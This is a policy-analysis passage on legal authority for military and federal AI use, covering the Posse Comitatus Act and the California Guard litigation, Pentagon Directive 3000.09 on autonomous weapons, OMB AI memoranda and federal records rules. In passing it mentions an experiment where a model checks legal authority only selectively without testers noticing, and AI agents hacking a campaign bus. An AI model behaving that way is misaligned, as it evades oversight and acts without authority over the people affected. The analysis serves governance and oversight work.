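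In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviews the history of the Posse Comitatus Act. The bill's sponsor, William Kimmel of Maryland, warned that a president could provoke resistance and then use it as an excuse for force. Breyer acknowledges that the debate was largely about whether Black Americans could vote in the South. The Act has an ugly origin, but it restrains any president who wants to use the Army as a national police force.

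The Act originally named only the Army. Congress later added the Air Force, and in December 2021 it added the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force. Defense Department rules had already long held the Navy and Marines to the same limits. A separate statute requires the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that bar service members from directly taking part in searches, seizures and arrests unless another law authorizes it.

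The Act does not cover the Coast Guard, according to the Oregon Legislature. National Guard soldiers serve part-time and normally answer to their state's governor, and the Act covers them only while they are in federal service. Whether the Act applies to a Guard soldier using the same drone can therefore change from one day to the next.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), the Act has worked mostly through the armed forces' own compliance. If so, replacing soldiers who know the rule with AI agents that don't check whether they are following it could remove much of the Act's protection without any change in the law.

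### Enforcement or support

Courts ask whether the military took a direct, active part in enforcing the law, whether its work pervaded the activities of civilian officials, or whether it subjected civilians to "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" military power. Breyer treats these as ways of asking whether the military enforced the law or actively helped enforce it, rather than helping only indirectly.

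Under past cases, the Navy may house and transport a prisoner for the FBI, and the Air Force may tell civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found a violation when a Navy investigator searched for people sharing child pornography and the findings became the basis for a search warrant. Both the Air Force and the investigator passed on information, but the difference seems to be that the Air Force gave a single tip, while the investigator was part of a systematic search for crimes.

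The Congressional Research Service notes that the armed forces may also act for their own military purposes, so an Army drone guarding a base could probably film a protest at the gate.

### The president's power to make an exception

Congress has written several narrow exceptions, such as one for enforcing quarantines. The broadest is the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes that lets the president deploy troops in three situations:

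- A state's governor or legislature asks for help against an insurrection.
- Unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the ordinary courts.
- Violence or conspiracy deprives people of their constitutional rights, and the state can't or won't protect them.

In the second and third situations, the president decides whether the conditions exist. He must also issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. President Eisenhower used the Act in 1957 to enforce court orders to desegregate schools in Little Rock, Arkansas.

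A 1792 law, the earliest predecessor of the provision on obstruction, required a judge to find first that the ordinary courts could not enforce federal law. A program could have checked for that finding, but Congress later dropped the requirement, so a program could now check only for the president's own decision.

Courts have rarely questioned such decisions. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about a militiaman who refused to report for duty during the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that the president judges whether an emergency exists. Breyer thinks the 1952 steel seizure case undermined that precedent by requiring courts to ask first whether the president has the power he claims.

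People under military surveillance may also struggle to challenge it in court. After the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in 1968, the Army gathered information on civilians while helping local authorities. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a group of citizens could not sue merely because the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. A crowd followed by a military drone might face the same obstacle.

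### Los Angeles and Chicago

When President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, he federalized the California National Guard, taking command of it from the governor, under Section 12406 instead of invoking the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 applies when there is an invasion or rebellion, or a danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Trump called up about 4,000 Guard members and sent 700 Marines. JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) calls the federalization the first use of the statute over a governor's objection.

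California sued over whether Trump could take command of the Guard and whether the troops then broke the Posse Comitatus Act. Breyer held a trial on the second question and ruled in September 2025 that they had. Troops had accompanied immigration officers on about 75% of their operations in the area through mid-July, and had blocked roads and set up perimeters. More than 300 troops supported about 200 federal agents at a marijuana farm over 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, although there was no specific threat there. A Marine had also put a veteran in flex cuffs for about 25 minutes at a federal building, but Breyer considered that incident too isolated to be a violation.

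The military knew that federalized troops could not enforce the law. Everyone at a June 7 briefing agreed on this, and the training slides listed 12 forbidden functions. The Defense Department then told the task force orally that a "constitutional exception" for protecting federal property, personnel and functions allowed four of them: security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth did not put the exception in writing until June 23, two weeks after the first troops arrived. Breyer held that no such exception exists.

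An Army representative also advised federal agencies by email to write "protection" instead of "security" and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance" in their requests for troops.

Breyer prohibited the troops in California from making arrests, controlling crowds, collecting evidence and doing similar work, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Dorman (2025) reported that he delayed the order until September 12 so the government could appeal. No appeals court appears to have decided whether he was right about the Posse Comitatus Act.

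In June 2025, Breyer ruled against Trump on the separate question of who commanded the Guard, but three Ninth Circuit judges put that ruling on hold within days. They wrote that their review "must be highly deferential," according to Reason's *Ninth Circuit* (2025).

The Supreme Court then took a narrower view of the President's power in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). On December 23, it refused to let Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago while the lawsuit continued. The majority concluded that "regular forces" likely means the military. If so, a president who wants to federalize the Guard because the regular forces can't enforce the law must first have legal authority to use the military to enforce it. The Posse Comitatus Act usually denies him that authority.

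The government answered that the President has inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. It also claimed that this doesn't count as executing the laws, so the Posse Comitatus Act wouldn't apply. The majority found it hard to see how the same work could then count as executing the laws under Section 12406.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about the reasoning. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with too few police nearby and no regular troops able to arrive in time. He wrote that the majority's approach would presumably still prevent the President from federalizing the Guard under this provision. He added that the order could lead presidents to use the regular military more often, and that it did not address the Insurrection Act.

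The Guard left Los Angeles after that decision. The government tried to drop its Ninth Circuit appeal, but the judges refused, partly to stop parties from avoiding unfavorable precedents that way, according to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). On October 23, 2026, the same three judges ruled 2–1 that Trump had unlawfully taken command of California's Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that the majority defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole, and found nothing close to that in Los Angeles. The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled after the government asked to withdraw its appeal.

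Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, sees little immediate effect from the ruling but considers it important because it confirms that courts can review decisions to federalize the Guard. The ruling binds later Ninth Circuit panels. According to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*, Guard troops were still in Washington, D.C., in late October under a different law. The Supreme Court has not settled how far judges may review a president's findings under Section 12406 or the Insurrection Act.

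### A drone over a crowd

Suppose an AI agent controls where military surveillance drones are sent, and an officer tells it to have them follow a crowd through a US city and send the video to immigration officers. The drones are unarmed, so the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons don't apply. The agent would have to answer four questions.

| What the agent has to know | Where it could look | Can software settle it? |
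|---|---|---|
| Whose force do the drones belong to? | The order that put the unit into federal or state service | Usually |
| Is the task law enforcement? | The request, and what the people who get the video will do with it | Only in clear cases |
| Has the president invoked an exception? | The proclamation and the statute it cites | Yes |
| Is the invocation valid? | Events in the city, and any court ruling | Only if a court has ruled |

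The order that puts a unit into federal service may be unlawful, as it was in California. But the agent could safely treat the order as valid for this purpose, because a unit in federal service is subject to the stricter rule.

It would be much harder to tell whether the drones are enforcing the law. A program that screened requests for the word "surveillance" would have let through one that said "detect, monitor, and report." The agent would do better to check who receives the video. Sending it to soldiers who guard a federal building looks like protection, while sending it to officers who are choosing whom to arrest looks more like the evidence collection that Breyer prohibited. An agency could avoid some of these judgments by designing the system to block video from going to civilian officers unless someone has recorded a valid exception.

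Software is best suited to searching for an exception. In Los Angeles, an agent would have found a presidential memorandum that cited Section 12406 and no other statute. Breyer noted that the Defense Department's published list of exceptions did not include that section, so an agent that relied on the list would have refused to help with law enforcement. It would also have refused to act on the "constitutional exception," which was not on the list either. The Defense Department could have added both to its list, though, so an authorization mandate would need to put the list in a statute.

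Whether an invocation is valid can remain uncertain for a long time. An agent would have had trouble predicting the Ninth Circuit's view of the Los Angeles deployment, since the same three judges first thought it likely lawful and two of them held it unlawful 16 months later. The agent might also have bad information. The Los Angeles Times reports that in a similar case about Portland, Oregon, an appeals panel sided with the government based partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. A court order is easier to check, but the agent would need current court records, because a higher court can suspend an order within hours.

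### When the proclamation looks unlawful

Suppose the president invokes the Insurrection Act against a march that every police report available to the agent describes as peaceful. Should the agent accept the proclamation?

The argument for deference is similar to the one in *Martin v. Mott*. If every soldier could reject the president's judgment that an emergency exists, nobody could rely on the army in a real one. The president may know about a threat that isn't in the police reports. An AI agent that wrongly refused could leave the judges in Kavanaugh's courthouse without help, and if many units used the same model, their agents might all refuse at once. Voters also didn't choose the company that trained the model.

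The argument against deferring is that a president could then create his own authority by signing a false document. Courts could correct this, but only long after the march was over. Human officers can at least object, which an agent that always deferred would never do. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the Los Angeles task force, objected to a plan to send troops to MacArthur Park on Father's Day, partly because the park would be crowded. A Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country, but the operation took place in July with a changed plan.

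The record of human troops is not very reassuring, however. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the task force's troops were trained to report violations, but there were no known reports.

The most workable rule for an authorization mandate is probably that the agent accepts a proclamation if it cites a listed statute and covers the right place and time, unless a court has blocked it. The agent could send its doubts to a lawyer outside the chain of command. Invoking the Insurrection Act lifts the ban on soldiers enforcing the law but doesn't suspend the Constitution, so the agent could accept the proclamation and still reject an illegal order that followed, such as one to shoot peaceful marchers.

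This rule would not stop a president willing to sign a false proclamation, but he would have to do it publicly and name the statute he relied on. That may matter, because the Trump administration declined to rely on the Insurrection Act even at trial, and Breyer suggested this was perhaps a tacit admission that it could not show state and local officials were unable or unwilling to act.

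## Pentagon review of autonomous weapons

If the drones in the previous example had been armed, they would have come under Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop them, and again before troops use them. The directive names the approvers and lists what they must find, so it is a useful model for an authorization mandate. But the officials approve a type of weapon, not each strike. A weapon that passed the review could attack without checking whether anyone had the authority to order the attack.

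### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and made no major change to it until January 2023, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch it and override it.

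A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or the particular group of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a column of tanks that an officer has picked out. It would be autonomous if she set it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the missile would then select which tanks to hit.

Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define the appropriate level. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every attack, since the directive also sets out how to approve weapons that attack without human intervention. An officer who decides where to send such a weapon, and for how long, may have exercised enough judgment.

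The directive doesn't apply to cyber tools, mines or unarmed vehicles. The AI agents that hacked the campaign bus in the example from O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have needed no approval under it. Four groups of weapons come under the directive but don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects such as incoming missiles;
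- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

Most of these exemptions make sense. A sailor may have only seconds to react to a missile, and shooting it down by mistake is usually less harmful than shooting a person.

### The review, step by step

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it finds. The drone would choose its own targets and isn't a defensive weapon, so it would need two approvals.

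| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow for it |
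| Limits on attacks | The design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target | Tests assess how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes both | Safeguards are in place, someone monitors for new risks, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
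| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

All three officials have to agree each time. Formal development begins only after early design work, so the Army could spend years on the drone before any senior official had to review it.

The Army needs a new review if it changes the drone's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings so substantially that the drone no longer fits what the officials approved. Commanders must also use the drone in ways that are consistent with the approval. If the officials approved it for attacking launchers in open desert, that approval would not let a commander send it into a city to look for trucks. Software could help enforce this by comparing the drone's location and type of target with the approval, but the directive doesn't require that.

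In cases of "urgent military need," any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. But a waiver seems to leave in place the rule on human judgment and the duty to have lawyers examine each weapon, because both also appear in other parts of the directive.

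An easier way to avoid the review may be to classify the weapon as exempt. The service developing a weapon must submit it for review. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. The department must document why a weapon is exempt, but Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who decides whether a review is necessary. The FBI's search program has a similar weakness, because it relies on agents to say whether they are searching for an American.

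### Who approves a strike

Once the Army has the drone, each attack needs separate authorization. Senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when and against whom troops may use force. A commander with authority over that kind of target then approves the strike, though superiors may reserve sensitive targets for a higher rank. Military lawyers advise on whether the strike is legal, but the commander decides.

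The directive requires people who authorize or operate autonomous weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but it doesn't require the weapons to check that those people have done so.

With the launcher drone, the commander would approve a mission rather than a target. She would choose the area and the hours, and the drone would find the launchers. The directive comes closest to an authorization check here, because the drone must stop or ask an operator before continuing if it can't keep its attack within the time and area she intended. It has to compare its planned attack with the limits the commander set, but it doesn't have to confirm that she had the authority to set them.

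An authorization mandate could fill that gap by requiring a signed mission order before a drone arms itself. The order would name the commander, the area, the hours and the permitted targets. The drone could carry the order on board, so the check would work even if the enemy jammed its radio. The check would stop a captain from approving a strike that the rules reserve for a general.

A check for legal authority would not stop a properly authorized mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorized them to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A check of his authority would have found nothing wrong. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions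 in the reports might have helped. He still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because he believes software can't judge what people in a chaotic street intend to do. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

Military doctrine is moving toward fewer human decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance describes people initiating actions today and AI initiating them in the future while people monitor. It also says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems." A Pentagon official said that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Both accounts can be true because the guidance is partly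 about the future.

The United States has also resisted an international rule that would require a check before each strike. In September 2026, US and Russian negotiators secured a change to a draft UN text so that it no longer required a person to verify targets selected by AI, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites The Washington Post.

### No public record of decisions

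The directive doesn't require anyone to publish approvals, refusals or waivers. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by congressional researchers, who knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When Human Rights Watch asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) asked similar questions over several months that year and could not find out either.

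Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could use details of a weapon's limits to defeat it. But the department could publish how many weapons it reviewed, refused and exempted without revealing those details. Until it does, the public can't tell whether the review is strict, whether officials approve everything, or whether the military services avoid it by calling their weapons semi-autonomous, though Congress may know more.

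The directive also sets no penalty for skipping the review. Someone who skipped it might face military discipline or lose their job, but only if a superior wanted to enforce the requirement.

### An order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. In the same memorandum, he told it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026). No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. There is no public sign that the department has waived the review for a particular weapon, though it might not announce a waiver.

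The department's AI strategy of January 2026 had already called for contracts to allow any lawful use. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. Anthropic refused such a change to its contract, partly over fully autonomous weapons. The strategy evidently left the directive in place, since Trump ordered the rewrite five months later.

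Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told a Senate hearing in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating." The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that his reasons include new threats and lessons from fighting Iran. He wants autonomous systems that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and space-based interceptors that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. He also thinks the policy should change more often.

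His examples don't show that the review is the obstacle. The directive doesn't apply to an unarmed vehicle that only looks for mines. The interceptor might need senior approval, but officials would grant that approval years before any launch, so the review wouldn't use up any of the 90 seconds.

The number of new weapons is a better argument for change. The Pentagon asked Congress to increase the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Three busy officials can't study every new drone closely, so they might delay useful weapons or approve them without much thought. They could delegate simpler cases and still keep a named approver and written criteria for each.

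Recent orders put more pressure on officials to approve weapons requests. In September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told staff to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The memo also requires approvers to count delay as a risk, which is fair when enemy drones are attacking troops. But if only refusals need an explanation, officials with doubts have a reason to approve the request anyway.

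### Bills to put limits into law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants a statute partly because the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and partly because the directive doesn't define its phrase about human judgment. Congress has dealt with nuclear weapons separately in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which states that US policy is to require "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them (quoted in Center for AI Policy, *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). This statement of policy doesn't cover other weapons.

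Four proposals from 2026 would go further, and they differ in what they would require someone to approve:

- **Senator Kelly's amendment** would put the directive into statute. Small Wars Journal reports that this would effectively override Trump's order to rewrite it.
- **Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act**, the bill on human authorization for lethal strikes, would also ban the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide."
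- **Senator Schiff's HALO Act** would protect whistleblowers as well as keep a human commander in charge, according to Gizmodo. That could help to expose a review that someone skipped.
- **Senator Gillibrand's bill** would add notice to Congress to its requirement of senior approval. To field a fully autonomous weapon, the Secretary of Defense would have to ask Congress for legislation, according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*.

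Kelly's amendment would do most to stop the department from repealing its own rules. But if it only copies the directive, it would require approval for a type of weapon, rather than for each strike as in Slotkin's bill, and would leave "appropriate" undefined. Gillibrand's bill would be the hardest for a president to get around, because approval would come from outside the executive branch. But Congress is slow and would struggle to consider dozens of new drones a year.

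Supporters also argue that limits protect US troops. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into attacking Americans or civilians. He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to turn allies against hosting US bases. Opponents answer that a statute would be harder to adapt as weapons and threats change. That is a good reason to let the department set technical standards, but a weaker reason to let it abolish the approval.

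Kelly's amendment has come furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in the annual defense bill, which the committee approved 18–9 in June. Kelly voted against the bill, partly because of its cost. On July 14, the full Senate voted 50–46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats opposed starting debate because of Trump's military action against Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version 219–206 on July 22. MeriTalk's summary of that version mentions a program for reporting AI incidents but no limits on autonomous weapons, so negotiators from the two chambers might have to agree to keep Kelly's amendment. In mid-November, lawmakers were still discussing what to add to the final bill.

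The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by October 1, 2027. It plans to ask Congress for special powers to buy weapons. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to a November 30 memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

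## Federal memoranda on AI use, and the duty to keep records

The weapons directive requires officials to approve a type of weapon, not each strike. Similarly, under the rules for most other federal AI, an agency reviews a use, such as matching faces or ranking job applicants, before it begins. After that, none of these rules requires the system or its user to confirm that a particular act has legal authority. Federal records law could at least preserve evidence of whether anyone checked, but agencies have wide discretion over which AI records to keep.

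### Orders and memoranda since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led to most of these documents. Under it, OMB issued M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. The order also required a national security memorandum, which Biden signed in October 2024, as Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2024) explains. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his administration has since replaced all three memoranda.

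| Document | Scope | Required practices | Waivers | National security systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Government and private AI | Told OMB to set minimum practices for agencies | Left to OMB | Left to a separate memorandum | Revoked January 2025 |
| M-24-10 and M-24-18 (2024) | Agencies' use and purchase of AI | Assessments, testing and human oversight for AI that affects rights or safety | By the agency's chief AI officer | Excluded | Replaced April 2025 |
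| National security memorandum and framework (2024) | AI in national security systems | Banned some uses; assessments, testing and oversight for high-impact ones | By the chief AI officer, for up to a year at a time | Covered | Rescinded June 2026 |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) | Agencies' use and purchase of AI | Assessments, testing and oversight for high-impact AI | By the chief AI officer, who must recertify them yearly | Excluded | In force |
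| M-26-04 (2025) | Language models that agencies buy | Contract terms on truthfulness and political neutrality | No provision | Excluded, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it | Expires December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | AI for national security | Orders new policies | Only from its rule on ending some companies' contracts | Covered | In force |

National security systems are, roughly, the computer systems that the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

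*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, compares M-24-10 with its successor, M-25-21. It describes such memoranda as "intermediate instruments," which turn broad principles into structures and procedures that agencies can follow. M-25-21 kept many of the earlier practices, so the change of president altered less than the table might suggest.

### One approval for every search

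Under M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that several police uses are high-impact, including digital forensics and identifying suspects. To use the AI agent that searches suspects' email, a federal police agency would therefore have to test it, assess its impact, train staff, monitor the results, arrange human oversight and, where appropriate, offer appeals.

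The impact assessment covers the agent's purpose, its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. It also includes comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The agency doesn't have to name the law that permits the searches, let alone the warrant for each one. The reviewer can raise concerns but has no power under the memorandum to stop the project.

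M-25-21 says that agencies "must continue to comply with applicable law," but this only restates the duty to have legal authority. It also requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases," which a supervisor could provide by watching the agent work without seeing a warrant.

The most useful provision may be the one requiring agencies to include fail-safes, when practicable, to minimize the risk of significant harm. An agency could treat an unauthorized search as such a harm and make its AI agent stop when it can't find a warrant. The agency could instead decide that fail-safes are only for malfunctions.

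M-25-21 doesn't prevent an agency from adding an authorization check. The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows human-written rules, so a simple program that matched account names against warrants wouldn't need its own impact assessment.

The companion memorandum on purchases, M-25-22, tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities," according to MeriTalk. An agency could reasonably decide that an AI agent that ignores the lack of a warrant isn't trustworthy, but that would be the agency's choice.

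### When human review removes the safeguards

An agency doesn't have to follow the practices for high-impact AI if it decides that the AI's output isn't the principal basis for a decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explained how this could work in an August 27, 2026, memorandum. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally treats a use as not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. If the official just approves the software's output, the use is high-impact. The agency also has to document its decision for the chief AI officer, who leads its work on AI.

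This distinction is sensible for hiring, provided that officials actually review the applications. It would work badly for searches, because the agent would already have opened the mailbox by the time an investigator read every email it found and formed her own view of the suspect.

OPM does require agencies to verify compliance with one specific law, veterans' preference, which gives veterans an advantage in federal hiring. Agencies must make sure that AI-assisted rankings apply it correctly, whether or not the AI is high-impact. In this respect, OPM's memorandum is closer to an authorization mandate than M-25-21 is, because it names a legal rule and requires agencies to check the AI's work against it. But the agencies are checking whether the ranking is correct, not whether they had authority to act.

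### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the required practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what happened after its journalists contacted 28 agencies:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
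- The Department of Labor said it had met every requirement, but it listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its own inventory showed that monitoring rules were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Department of Energy relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records system.
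- The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories.

The missing inventories from Justice and Homeland Security matter most for an authorization mandate, because those departments investigate, arrest and detain people. Homeland Security was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and compare their faces with a database. The department had been in a shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline. The department may have put safeguards in place, but outsiders couldn't tell without the inventory.

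Few agencies used waivers. A chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop described only one waiver in use, which waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had already classified that tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. The National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances," according to the National Law Review.

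The low number of waivers isn't strong evidence of compliance, since an agency that can relabel a tool has little reason to request a waiver. An authorization mandate would be harder to avoid if it applied to a specific act, such as opening a mailbox, whether or not the agency considered the AI important.

### Stronger terms for political neutrality

OMB has gone further to control the political views that language models express. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB M-26-04, 2025) sets out contract terms that require models to be truthful and not to favor "ideological dogmas." Under the memorandum, agencies should make these terms "material to eligibility and payment," so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to fix a violation.

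An authorization mandate could carry the same penalty, letting an agency refuse to pay for an AI agent that searched mailboxes without checking for a warrant.

Enforcement could still be weak. Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate their own models. OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose a model's weights. That may protect trade secrets, but the auditing experiment described earlier suggests that testers without access to the weights and training data could fail to notice that a model checks for authority only selectively.

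### National security systems

Biden's national security memorandum came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned some uses of AI outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people "based solely on their exercise of rights protected under the Constitution," let it make the final decision on someone's asylum claim, or remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

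The ban on tracking would have been hard to enforce with software because it applied only if the agency acted with a forbidden "intent or purpose." A program can look up a warrant much more easily than it can determine why an official wants someone followed. The word "solely" also meant that an official could have avoided the ban by giving a second reason, such as a vague security concern.

The framework came closest to an authorization check when it required "appropriate processes for escalation and senior-leadership approval" for high-impact AI. This could have created a legal precondition, but the framework didn't name the approver or require the AI system to check for the approval. Its waiver rules were stricter in some ways than those in M-25-21. Chief AI officers could waive safeguards, but not the bans, and had to report each waiver to the head of their department and the president's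 national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which almost certainly includes the framework. He did so in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive and gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems. No such policy appears to be public. M-25-21 doesn't cover those systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies' other systems from its practices for high-impact AI.

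NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism has merit because nobody has to show that surveillance is authorized before it starts.

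NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, which could affect who runs an authorization check. If a supplier built an agent that refused to search without a warrant, and only the supplier could change that rule, officials might claim that the agent violated this policy. They would have less reason to object to a check that the agency ran itself, but the agency could switch that check off.

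### Which AI records agencies must keep

Under an authorization mandate, agencies would need records showing whether the agent performed its checks. The Federal Records Act already requires agencies to document their decisions, procedures and "essential transactions." A federal record is information that an agency makes or receives in its public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its activities or because the information is valuable. Agencies may destroy records only under schedules approved by the National Archives.

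In August 2026, the National Archives told agencies how to apply the Federal Records Act to AI. Using an AI tool does not by itself create a record, as Graham reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts, outputs and audit trails may become records if an agency relies on them in a decision, uses them for official business, circulates them or adds them to its systems. The agency can destroy those that are "transitory" when it no longer needs them, and those that are "intermediary" once it has created the next version.

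These rules make sense for office work, since few people would want the government to store every unused search result forever. But the five common uses of AI listed in the guidance all involve research, summaries, drafts or transcripts. The list doesn't include agents that take actions, though the National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

A log of an AI agent's email search would probably count as a record, because the agency used the agent for official business. A log of a refusal is less certain to count. If an investigator requested a search without a warrant and the agent refused, the agency might argue that the log isn't a record because nobody relied on the result. Yet an inspector would learn a lot from logs showing that an investigator made 30 such requests in a month.

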